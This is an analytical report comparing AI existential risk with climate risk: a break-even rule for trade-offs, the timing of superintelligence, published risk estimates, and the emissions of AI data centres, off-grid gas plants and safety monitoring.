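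*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society for years, until a shock that it would once have survived makes it collapse. The paper describes a scenario set in 2040 in which four problems each make the others harder to fix: fake evidence has ruined public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, states watch their citizens closely, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

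The shock in such a story could come from outside AI, for example from a climate disaster. If Kasirzadeh is right, climate damage could matter even to people who expect no quarrel over AI. The account is hard to use in a calculation because Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the breaking point lies, and her graph of mounting damage has no units on its time axis. Work of this kind helps an analyst find side effects that a simple sum would miss, but the analyst still has to estimate their size some other way.

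### The break-even rule

Let pA be the probability of an AI catastrophe and pC the probability of a climate catastrophe, and assume for now that they are independent. A measure lowers the first by *a* and raises the second by *c*. The chance of avoiding both is then

without the measure: (1 − pA)(1 − pC)

with the measure: (1 − pA + a)(1 − pC − c)

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves a(1 − pC − c) − c(1 − pA). The measure improves the odds of avoiding both catastrophes when this is positive, that is, when

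a(1 − pC − c) > c(1 − pA)

The rule includes the terms in brackets because preventing one catastrophe achieves little, by this measure, if the other happens anyway. When both probabilities are small, these terms are close to 1 and the rule is approximately *a* > *c*.

In an invented example, pA is 10%, pC is 2%, *a* is 1 percentage point and *c* is 0.1 point. The left side is 0.01 × 0.979 = 0.00979 and the right side is 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009, so the measure passes easily. It raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes from 88.2% to about 89.1%. It would break even if it raised the climate risk by almost 1.1 points.

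Even a side effect of 0.1 percentage points is large. If the chance of a climate catastrophe grew in proportion to warming, raising it from 2% to 2.1% would take 5% more warming. Current policies are projected to lead to 2.8 °C, so 5% more is 0.14 °C. By the IPCC's conversion, that would take about 310 billion tonnes of CO2, or seven years of global emissions. The chance of extreme outcomes probably rises more steeply than this, so the emissions needed could be much lower. Still, a measure against AI risk would more easily do this much harm by disrupting climate policy worldwide than through the emissions of its own data centres.

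Now drop the assumption of independence, and suppose that the extra climate damage raises AI risk by an amount *r*. The measure's real effect on AI risk is then a − r, and the rule becomes

(a − r)(1 − pC − c) > c(1 − pA)

If *r* is half a point, the gain in the example shrinks from 0.89 points to 0.40. If *r* is about 0.91 points, the gain disappears. Ord's suggestion that climate change raises AI risk by a tenth helps to judge whether an *r* that large is plausible. If he is right, climate change accounts for about 0.9 points of a 10% AI risk, so the measure would have to double the entire strain of climate change to cancel its own benefit. For a weaker measure, with *a* and *c* both a tenth as large, a 10% increase in that strain would be enough.

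Only climate damage short of catastrophe belongs in *r*, because once a climate catastrophe has happened, avoiding both catastrophes is no longer possible, whether or not an AI catastrophe follows.

The rule so far treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an online reference entry, considers this assumption usually fair when both are existential. It is much less fair if the AI catastrophe is extinction and the climate catastrophe is what Kemp and colleagues call a global catastrophe, the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Let *w* be the number of times worse the AI catastrophe is, and count a world that suffers both as having suffered only the worse one. The rule for independent risks becomes

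a(w − pC − c) > c(1 − pA)

Suppose a different measure lowers AI risk by only 0.1 point and raises climate risk by 1 point. It fails badly with equal weights and passes only if *w* exceeds about 9. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive would reject the measure, setting *w* at about 4 because extinction would kill four times as many people as a climate catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity. Someone who also counts future generations, and expects humanity to recover from the climate catastrophe, might set *w* in the thousands and accept the measure, and better forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

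The rule also omits the ordinary damage from extra warming, which the analyst has to add separately. Extra warming harms people through heat, floods and lost crops even if no catastrophe follows, and this damage is close to certain.

### State risks, step risks and delay

The rule compares two fixed probabilities, but many proposals are about timing. In July 2026, for example, the non-profit research group AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Analysts judge a delay using a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

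A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, and it builds up with time. For example, the longer humanity lives without a defence against asteroids, the more likely a collision becomes. This is a reason to leave the dangerous state quickly. A step risk comes from a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, and people face it once. *State vs. step risk* points out that a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the step safer.

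Climate change resembles a state risk, except that the danger each year grows with the CO2 already in the air. Some remedies carry step risks, such as a geoengineering project going wrong when it starts.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compared the AI risk that delaying superintelligence would remove with the state risk it would add. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. For the state risks, he used Ord's estimates of one in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much less for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together they add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less than the yearly reduction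 in AI risk. On these figures, a delay from 2026 to 2040 would lower AI risk by 14 percentage points and add about 0.04 points of state risk, roughly a third of it from climate change.

The result depends on the guess about safety research. McAleese also thinks the step risks from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are a much stronger reason for haste than climate change. He puts these risks at about 8% for the century, close to Ord's figure for AI, and a safe superintelligence might help people get through them. He also allows that climate change might matter indirectly, because people desperate for relief from severe warming might reject any slowdown of a technology they expected to help.

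Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when waiting should stop. Let *h* be the background risk of extinction per year, and let s(t) be the chance that a system deployed at time *t* turns out safe. The chance of surviving until then and deploying safely is

e^(−ht) × s(t)

The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is highest at the launch time t where s′(t)/s(t) = h. Here s(t) is the chance that a launch at time t is safe, and h is the yearly background risk. People should wait as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If the danger of launching shrinks by about 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to about 1%.

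Climate risk barely changes the best launch date. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 per century adds about 0.001 percentage points to the yearly background risk, which in this example brings the date forward by about five weeks. Ten times as much climate risk would bring it forward by a little less than a year. Binder's model assumes that a safe launch ends the background risk completely, which favours launching sooner. The calculation also spreads the climate risk evenly over the century, although much of it comes late.

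Some people think the state risks are larger than this. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something seems to stop nearly all of them from spreading through space. A runaway AI is a poor explanation because it would probably spread and be visible itself, so a danger that comes before AI may be a better one. The argument is speculative, because the obstacle may lie in the distant past, for example if life almost never begins.

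A change of values can matter more than any of these probabilities. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If so, launching at once is better for them than never launching unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The harm from waiting comes from ordinary deaths, about 2.5% of people a year, and climate catastrophe matters very little by comparison. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the call for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom left the interests of future generations to later work, so the paper does not show how to minimise existential risk.

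### Published estimates for the two catastrophes

These calculations rely heavily on Ord's figures, which are among many published estimates. Aird, a researcher on existential risk, collected such estimates in a database last updated in May 2020. Its sources are a conference poll, a survey of researchers, a report by Pamlin and Armstrong, and individuals including Ord, Roman Duda, Buck Shlegeris and James Fodor.

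| Estimate by | Outcome | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 (median answer) | 5% | – |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.01% |
| Duda, 2016 | Share of humanity's future potential lost to the risk of more than 5 °C of warming | – | 0.1–2% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2017 | "Extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction | 5% | – |
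| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 50% | – |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, by one route | 0.05% | – |

Leaving aside the zero at the bottom of Pamlin and Armstrong's range, the AI figures differ by a factor of 1,000 and the climate figures by a factor of 200. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change. Combining Fodor's figure with the top of Duda's range would make climate change 40 times as dangerous as AI.

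Most of the other figures are, like Ord's, personal judgements. Ord offers his only as a guide to the order of magnitude. Fodor produced his mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also said 10%, admitted that he had made the figure up and would give different ones if asked again. Aird calculated Duda's range by multiplying two of Duda's guesses. Many of the estimators had also talked to one another or seen each other's figures, so the cluster between 5% and 10% is weaker evidence than it looks.

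The estimates in the table also cover different outcomes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether Ord's 10% includes people slowly surrendering power to AI systems or deliberately misusing them. None of the estimates accounts for AI developments of the past few years. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely.

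### Ranking policies with uncertain numbers

Critics doubt that anyone should choose policies with numbers like these. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter on the study of existential risk, warns of "response risk", the danger that researchers will recommend actions that do more harm than good. It urges researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, learn from fields such as disaster research, and involve the public in the judgement.

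The critics are right that the estimates cannot support a precise ranking, but the break-even rule depends less on them than one might expect. With the most extreme figures from the table, the smallest acceptable ratio of *a* to *c* ranges only from about 0.5 to 1.02. People whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a thousand could therefore use nearly the same test.

Their disagreement also affects their estimates of *a* and *c*, because a measure usually removes a share of a risk rather than a fixed number of percentage points. If a measure cuts AI risk by a tenth of its level and raises climate risk by a hundredth of its level, the benefit is 1,000 times the harm on Ord's figures. With Fodor's figure for AI risk and the top of Duda's range for climate risk, the harm is four times the benefit.

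An analyst can still report where the answer changes. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, this measure is worth adopting for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is at least about a tenth as likely as a climate catastrophe. Ord and Shlegeris would both accept it without having to agree on a probability. If racing ahead of a rival raises AI risk, *a* is negative, and a racing policy that also adds to climate risk fails the test at every probability in the table.

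## Emissions from AI computing and from policies to stay ahead in AI

Some governments and companies believe the world is safer if the more careful developer stays ahead in AI. Acting on that belief can mean burning more gas and coal. Researchers can roughly estimate the total emissions from AI computing, but the share caused by efforts to stay ahead is much harder to estimate.

### From chips to carbon dioxide

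A computer chip uses electricity to calculate and gives it off again as heat, and a data centre uses more electricity to carry the heat away. Power stations have to supply all of this at the moment the chips draw it. A station that burns coal or gas releases CO2. Gas also adds methane, a stronger greenhouse gas, because natural gas is mostly methane and some of it escapes unburnt from wells, pipelines and engines. The basic sum is

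emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity

Better chips reduce the electricity needed for a given task, and cleaner power stations reduce the emissions from each unit.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One TWh supplies about 85,000 American homes for a year. Data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide in 2025, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total.

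Most data centres also store files, run websites and process payments. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by Kauf (2026), projects that by 2030 electricity use will triple in data centres designed for AI and rise 40% in conventional ones. Together with the IEA's totals, these rates imply that AI data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030.

This growth comes even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, by the IEA's estimate. People are using AI more, and for tasks that need more energy. A request to an AI agent or a video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

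Data centre emissions are modest on a world scale. The IEA's *AI and climate change* attributes about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year to data centres' electricity use, or 0.5% of the 35,000 million tonnes from burning fuel worldwide. The share rises to 1% by 2030 in its main projection and to 1.4% if AI spreads faster. The April 2026 update projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's power stations. Electricity use doubles by 2030, but emissions don't double until 2035 because grids are getting cleaner.

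These figures cover all data centres, so they overstate the part due to AI. They also leave out backup generators, methane leaks and chip manufacturing.

### The Harvard count of American data centres

A Harvard team has produced a more detailed estimate for the United States. No public list of the country's largest data centres exists, so the team compiled its own list of 403 and checked each one against satellite images (Dominici, 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*). Because the researchers could not observe how heavily each site was used, they modelled several levels of use. Their estimates of electricity use ranged from 68 to 99 TWh for the year from May 2024 to April 2025, with a central figure of 82 TWh.

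They then assumed that each site's electricity came from the average mix of power plants in its regional grid, and used government data on those plants to calculate the emissions. The total was 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, with a range of 21 to 31 million, which is about as much as Denmark emits. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity. Generating a unit of electricity emitted more than twice as much carbon in Wyoming as in Oregon.

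Dominici, the study's senior author, said the result was two to three times what earlier studies had found (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). The last peer-reviewed estimate, 10.5 million tonnes, used data from 2018, so much of the difference is probably due to growth in the industry, and the older work may have been right at the time. The Harvard team also avoided the companies' own sustainability reports, in which companies often subtract renewable power they have bought under contract, even if the building itself draws on a grid that burns gas. Outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott that modelling was reasonable because companies disclose so little.

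Even if its estimates are accurate, the study is of limited use for judging a policy because it gives each data centre an average share of its grid's emissions. A new data centre might keep open an old coal plant that would otherwise have closed, or it might lead a utility to build a solar farm. The average captures neither effect, so the study estimates a data centre's footprint but not what emissions would have been without the data centre. The study period also ended before most of the industry's shift to off-grid gas.

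### Why off-grid gas emits more

Off-grid gas means gas generators built at a data centre to power it without a grid connection. A connection can take four to seven years, according to *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026). The AI company xAI did not wait for one and reportedly had its first large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compared the options in October 2026 in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather 2026). He gives emissions in kilograms of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour (a millionth of a TWh). CO2-equivalent counts methane as the amount of CO2 with a similar warming effect.

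| Source of power | Emissions (kg of CO2-equivalent per MWh) |
|---|---|
| Reciprocating gas engines, off-grid | About 740 |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines, off-grid | About 705 |
| Fuel cells or combined-cycle gas plant on site | 7–10% above the US grid average |
| Average grid power in Texas, the mid-Atlantic region or the whole country | About 410–430, from Hausfather's percentages |

Most of the gap comes from wasted heat. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator and lets its hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam, which drives a second generator, so it gets more electricity from the same gas. But large combined-cycle turbines are reportedly on back order into the 2030s, and developers who can't wait buy small engines and mobile turbines instead. Counting only CO2, these emit 31% to 63% more than the grid.

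Methane accounts for the rest. Hausfather assumes that 2.3% of the gas leaks before it reaches the generator, and engines release about another 2.8% unburnt. The grid figures also include methane leaks from the grid's gas supply and from coal mines, so the comparison is fair.

Hausfather repeated the calculation for seven regions where off-grid projects cluster. In six of them, engines and simple turbines emitted 36% to 95% more than the local grid. The exception was Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal supplies nearly 60% of the power. His equipment data are limited because developers have named the machines for only about 30% of the planned capacity. If the rest is fuel cells, average emissions will be lower.

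The gap is also likely to widen over time. A gas plant on the grid can run less when wind and solar farms produce more power, but an off-grid generator has no other source to replace its output unless its owner adds solar panels and batteries or later connects to the grid.

### Where the highest forecasts come from

*Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (Newsroom America, November 2026) summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article that counted more than 115 gigawatts (GW) of planned off-grid gas at American data centres, over twice California's peak demand. The plants could emit 345 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035, about as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres that year. Both figures can be correct only if almost every other data centre runs on clean power.

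Some forecasts are higher. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, calculated that 99 proposed gas plants with 126 GW of capacity would emit 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year at normal rates of use. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, a newsletter by an energy writer, scaled this up to the 189 GW counted by the research group Global Energy Monitor and got 447 million tonnes, although the multiplication gives 477 million. Using a much higher estimate from the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, Nelder put the upper end at 662 million tons a year, or 45% of the US power industry's emissions.

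Dividing emissions by capacity shows how much the assumptions differ.

| Estimate | Capacity | Emissions a year | Emissions per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and Chediak | 126 GW | 318 million tonnes of CO2 | 2.5 million tonnes |
| *MIT Technology Review*, in Newsroom America | 115 GW | 345 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 3.0 million tonnes |
| Olya Irzak of Frost Methane, quoted by Hausfather | 50 GW | About 250 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 5.1 million tonnes |

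By Hausfather's figures, one GW of engines and simple turbines running at full capacity all year would emit about 6.3 million tonnes. They can't all run at that level, because an off-grid site needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden jumps in demand. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need, which limits average use to between 59% and 77% of capacity, and emissions to between 3.7 and 4.9 million tonnes per GW. Irzak's figure is slightly above this range. The other two are below it, which is consistent with cleaner equipment or lighter use.

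Air permits produce high numbers for a similar reason, since they set a ceiling and actual emissions are usually lower. *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* (Taft, 2026), a WIRED investigation, found that permit documents for gas projects at just 11 campuses would allow more than 129 million tons a year. The Texas Tribune noted that actual emissions are usually below permitted levels when it reported on nine Texas plants with permits for over 130 million tons. Researchers cited in Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* say data centres may come closer to their ceilings than most power plants because their demand is steadier.

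Estimates differ mainly over how many plants will be built. Developers often propose the same data centre in several places to see who offers the best terms, so a list of proposals counts some projects more than once. The market research firm Cleanview found that only 4.9 GW of the planned capacity was operating in late 2026 and 15.8 GW was under construction. Together these make 20.7 GW, near the middle of the 15 to 27 GW that the IEA expects to power data centres by 2030. At 3 million tonnes per GW, they would emit about 62 million tonnes a year, less than a fifth of the 345 million in the headlines.

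Even a small share of gas power can account for most of the emissions in a forecast. British officials judged that emissions from the country's data centres would be negligible. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* gave a much higher estimate by assuming that gas supplies a modest part of the electricity. The two forecasts differed far more in their assumptions about the source of the power than about the number of computers.

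### The argument for staying ahead

Among the measures against AI risk, the policy of staying ahead is the one most likely to add to these totals.

The argument for staying ahead in AI is roughly that somebody will soon build extremely powerful AI, whatever any single developer decides. Whoever builds it first can set standards for the rest, or can stop to test a dangerous system without losing the lead. Some developers and states would use that position more carefully than others. To stay ahead, they need the most compute, and to get it quickly they need the power plants that can be ready soonest, which at present are gas plants.

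Only the last step harms the climate. A person could accept all the earlier steps and still insist on clean power, though this would cause some delay. The effect on AI risk depends on the earlier steps, and each can fail. Rivals may respond to a new data centre by building their own, so that both sides burn more gas and neither gains time. Nearly every competitor also considers itself the careful one. Even a developer that gets six months ahead gains no safety if it spends those months extending its lead.

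The US government also sees AI as a race, but it has other reasons for wanting to win. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to revive the coal industry, which told officials to find regions where coal plants could power AI data centres. Another order, in July 2025, sped up federal permits for large data centres and the equipment that powers them. The equipment it listed included gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar. The order presented data centres as a way to extend the country's lead in technologies vital to national security, and the AI plan the administration released that day was titled "Winning the Race". An American lead might reduce the risk of misuse or war, but the orders are also meant to create jobs, increase exports and expand the coal industry. An analyst who attributed all their emissions to AI safety would include many that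 should be attributed to industrial policy.

Companies use similar language to explain their gas plants. In 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was building what was needed for "U.S. AI leadership". The spokesperson also said that where OpenAI needed gas in the near term, it worked with partners on efficient generation.

Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety-focused developer, fits the argument more closely. In *BRIEFING*, a critical review of the industry's climate record, Joshi (2026) reports that the company suggested in July 2025 that the US government set a target for building gas power. In late 2026 Anthropic said that much of the new generation for its data centres would be gas, because developers can build it quickly, and promised to invest in carbon removal. In November it agreed to buy 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion. Joshi estimates that these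 would emit about 6 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. Yet Fowlie points out that some of the leading AI companies have also called for a slower race. A company can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. In that case, its gas plants are partly a result of the race.

### What commerce would have built anyway

Fowlie's evidence suggests that profit alone explains most of the rush. Estimates put off-grid gas power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid power. A data centre that draws one GW all year would therefore pay about $40 million to $660 million more for off-grid gas. Companies pay the extra because the first to release a better model takes customers from the others. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in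 2026. They would spend nearly as much if their announcements never mentioned AI safety.

By 2026, most of AI's energy went into inference (running finished models for users) and no longer into training new ones, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a reader's notes on the International Energy Agency's full report. Staying ahead in capability depends heavily on training and research. Inference is mainly a commercial service, although its revenue also pays for the research.

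Timing doesn't help much to separate the effect of government policy from that of demand for AI. Developers announced the great majority of the planned gas plants after the start of 2025, when the US government began issuing its orders, but demand for AI was also rising rapidly then. The IEA's forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 hardly changed, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh a year later, because shortages of turbines, transformers and memory chips limited what anyone could build. An order that waives a permit can't relieve these shortages, but it may still change which kind of generator a developer chooses, or keep open a coal plant that would have closed.

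If a developer would have connected to the grid straight away without the policy, off-grid gas adds only the difference in emissions between the two supplies, about 300 kg per megawatt-hour, or some 40% of the plant's emissions. If the developer would have waited five years for a connection, everything the plant emits in those years is extra. If the computing would have moved abroad, perhaps to a country that relies more on coal, the policy might even lower global emissions.

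Fowlie argues that a company in a commercial race values speed far more than society does, because much of the winner's gain is profit that a rival would otherwise have made. A pollution charge that covers the damage may then be too small to change the company's behaviour. In September 2026, New Jersey fined the data-centre company DataOne $1.1 million after satellite pictures revealed 62 gas generators, but that sum is trivial compared with the value of opening months earlier.

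A defender of staying ahead could argue that speed might be worth more than Fowlie allows, because society also gains if a careful company wins. This argument holds only if the lead makes AI safer. If the race makes AI more dangerous, speed has a negative value for everyone outside the company, and the case for restraint is stronger than Fowlie makes it.

This evidence doesn't measure how much off-grid gas power is due to the safety argument. In the calculation below, the low case attributes to that argument a tenth of the off-grid gas now running or under construction. The high case attributes half of all planned plants to it, using the highest forecast. The high case strongly favors critics of the policy, because many of those plants are only proposals and developers expect to make a lot of money from the rest.

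### Compute spent on testing and monitoring

Other measures against AI risk need compute too. Auditing a model before release means running it through many tasks and examining the results. A text answer from a leading model takes about 0.34 watt-hours, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. If an agent's task took a thousand times as much and the auditors ran a million tasks, the audit would use 340 megawatt-hours. The 403 data centres in the Harvard study used that much in a little over two minutes. At those sites' average emissions, the audit would release about 100 tonnes of CO2, so a thousand such audits a year would release 0.1 million tonnes.

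Monitoring uses more electricity because it runs continuously. Companies run extra models that check what users ask and what the main model answers or does. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that one such set of filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run its model. If monitoring raised the electricity use of every AI data centre by the same share in 2030, the extra electricity would be about 120 TWh and the extra emissions about 40 million tonnes, based on the average emissions per unit of electricity implied by the IEA's projections. A system that added only 1% would cause less than 2 million tonnes of extra emissions.

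The real effect is probably smaller than in either calculation. When chips are scarce, a company that uses some of them to monitor its models has fewer left to serve paying customers. The data centre uses about as much electricity as before, but the company earns less revenue. Monitoring adds emissions only to the extent that it leads someone to build more capacity.

Audits and monitoring also avoid the main weakness of a policy of staying ahead in AI, because their benefit doesn't depend on beating anyone. This gives a government worried about both AI risk and climate risk a reason to try them first, although they can't provide everything that supporters of staying ahead hope to gain from a lead.

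### Ten years of emissions in degrees

These amounts can be converted to warming at the rate given earlier, about 0.00045 °C per billion tonnes of CO2. The lower path for all data centres follows the IEA's projections from 2026 to 2035, which total about 3 billion tonnes. The higher path adds 662 million tonnes in each of the ten years, as if every planned American gas plant were already built and none replaced other power.

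| Emissions from 2026 to 2035 | Total CO2 | Warming | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, lower path | 3 billion tonnes | 0.0014 °C | 0.0008–0.0019 °C |
| All data centres, higher path | 9.6 billion tonnes | 0.0043 °C | 0.0026–0.0060 °C |
| Due to staying ahead, low case | 0.06 billion tonnes | 0.00003 °C | 0.00002–0.00004 °C |
| Due to staying ahead, high case | 3.3 billion tonnes | 0.0015 °C | 0.0009–0.0021 °C |

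The table counts methane as if it were CO2. This is a rough approximation, because methane warms the climate strongly for a decade or two and then mostly disappears.

By this measure, staying ahead in AI would add little to climate change. The world emits 3.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in about four weeks. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the IEA's latest outlook puts the world on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century. The high case would add less than a thousandth of that warming.

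The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion. If the chance of a climate catastrophe is 2% and grows in proportion to warming, emitting 3.3 billion tonnes raises it by about 0.001 percentage points. Catastrophic risk may rise more steeply, but even if the true figure were ten times as large, a policy of staying ahead would pass the test if it lowered AI risk by just over 0.01 percentage points. For someone who puts AI risk at 10%, as Ord does, that is about a thousandth of the risk. The policy's merits therefore depend almost entirely on whether it makes AI safer or more dangerous.

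Even a small fraction of a degree of warming harms people. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a tonne of CO2 at about $190. At that rate, emissions in the high case would cause about $630 billion of damage, much of it in poor countries, and emissions in the low case would cause about $11 billion.

The ten-year limit also understates the emissions from gas plants, which can run for thirty years or more. If developers built all 115 GW and ran it for thirty years at 345 million tonnes a year, it would emit over 10 billion tonnes and add nearly 0.005 °C of warming. Musfika Mishi, an analyst at the consultancy BloombergNEF, warned of this kind of "fossil fuel lock-in", according to Newsroom America. It may not happen everywhere, because once a grid connection arrives, owners can move mobile turbines to another site or keep them as backup that runs for only a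 few hours a year. But an owner who has paid for a generator and a pipeline has a strong reason to keep using them if gas is cheap.

A share of world emissions is also a poor guide to the effect on a national target. The same 345 million tonnes equal 23% of what the US power industry emitted in 2025. Joshi reports that fossil fuels made up 26% of the capacity waiting to connect to American grids in August 2024 and 51% two years later. The IEA expects data centres to be one of the few sectors whose emissions rise until 2030, so their share will grow faster if other sectors cut theirs. If the world's emissions from burning fuel fell by 45% by 2035, the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for data centres would be 1.8% of the remainder.

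## Whether clean power and climate programmes speed up AI

AI companies need electricity, and much of climate policy aims to produce more of it without burning fossil fuels. A government that speeds up permits for solar farms, nuclear plants, batteries or power lines might therefore speed up AI as well. This would raise AI risk only if the measure adds power, AI companies get some of it, and a lack of power had been holding them back. The extra computing would also have to bring more capable systems sooner and leave less time for safety work. If any of these conditions is only barely met, the effect on AI risk will be small.

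### What limits the growth of AI

Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest one in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was roughly three times what TSMC could produce. He has also said that the bottleneck is the supply of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and not electricity. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory chips are scarce too, and the IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

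Other evidence suggests that the grid limits how fast data centres can expand. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls grid connection the binding constraint, because it can take 4 to 10 years in many regions, while building a data centre takes only two or three. Transformers, switchgear and batteries are also in short supply, and developers were likely to delay or cancel close to half of the US data centres planned for 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026).

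Both accounts can be true. If a site in Virginia has to wait for a transformer, its owner can send the chips to a site in Texas that already has power. Individual projects then wait for years while the world's total computing capacity still grows as fast as chip factories allow. The two limits also affect each other. CNAS point out that a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. A clean-power programme could therefore raise chip production some years later, even if it makes no difference now.

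Money is a weaker candidate for the main bottleneck on AI, although The Information describes it as the primary one. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Lenders supplied nearly that much for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Google and Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. This is one company's experience during a boom, so it is poor evidence of what lenders would do in a slump.

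The price of electricity matters much less to these companies than how soon they can get it. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt AI data centre on the US grid with a total cost of $8.5 billion a year. The model's assumptions imply that electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of this, or 7%, so doubling its price would raise total costs by only 7%.

Climate measures therefore differ in how much they could speed up AI. A subsidy that makes wind power cheaper would hardly affect a data centre developer's plans. A new nuclear plant usually takes many years to build, so it can't relieve a shortage next year. Faster grid connections could have the largest effect. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) examines them as a climate measure because developers who wait too long for a connection turn to gas. Batteries may also help by smoothing the load of an AI data centre, which can swing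 by more than half its rated capacity within a second. A smoother load makes the site easier to connect.

### The clean power that AI companies have contracted

Technology companies buy most of their clean power through power purchase agreements. These are long-term promises to buy a plant's output, which help its developer borrow the money to build it. BloombergNEF (2026) counted corporate deals for 55.9 GW of clean power worldwide in 2025. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed 49% of this, about 27 GW. Meta and Amazon alone contracted 20.4 GW, including 4.7 GW of nuclear power, according to ESG Post's *Global corporate clean PPA volumes fall 10% in 2025, says BloombergNEF*. By late February 2026, the four companies had contracted about 135 GW in total, according to the data firm S&P Global. Data centre operators' conditional agreements with planned small nuclear reactors grew from 25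 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in April 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

These totals are several times the roughly 30 GW that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, but AI has gained less power than they suggest. They count each plant at its maximum output, and a solar farm averages perhaps a quarter of its maximum. Some of the plants are not new. In October 2026 Google contracted nearly 3.6 GW from the nuclear fleet of the utility Constellation Energy (Enerdata, *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)*, 2026), and a contract with a reactor that already runs may not add any electricity. Many contracts also supply a grid far from the buyer's data centres. Microsoft, with about 40 GW under contract in 26 countries, matched its whole electricity use in 2025 with renewable energy, S&P Global (2026)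 reports, but this was an accounting match that added up purchases and certificates over the year.

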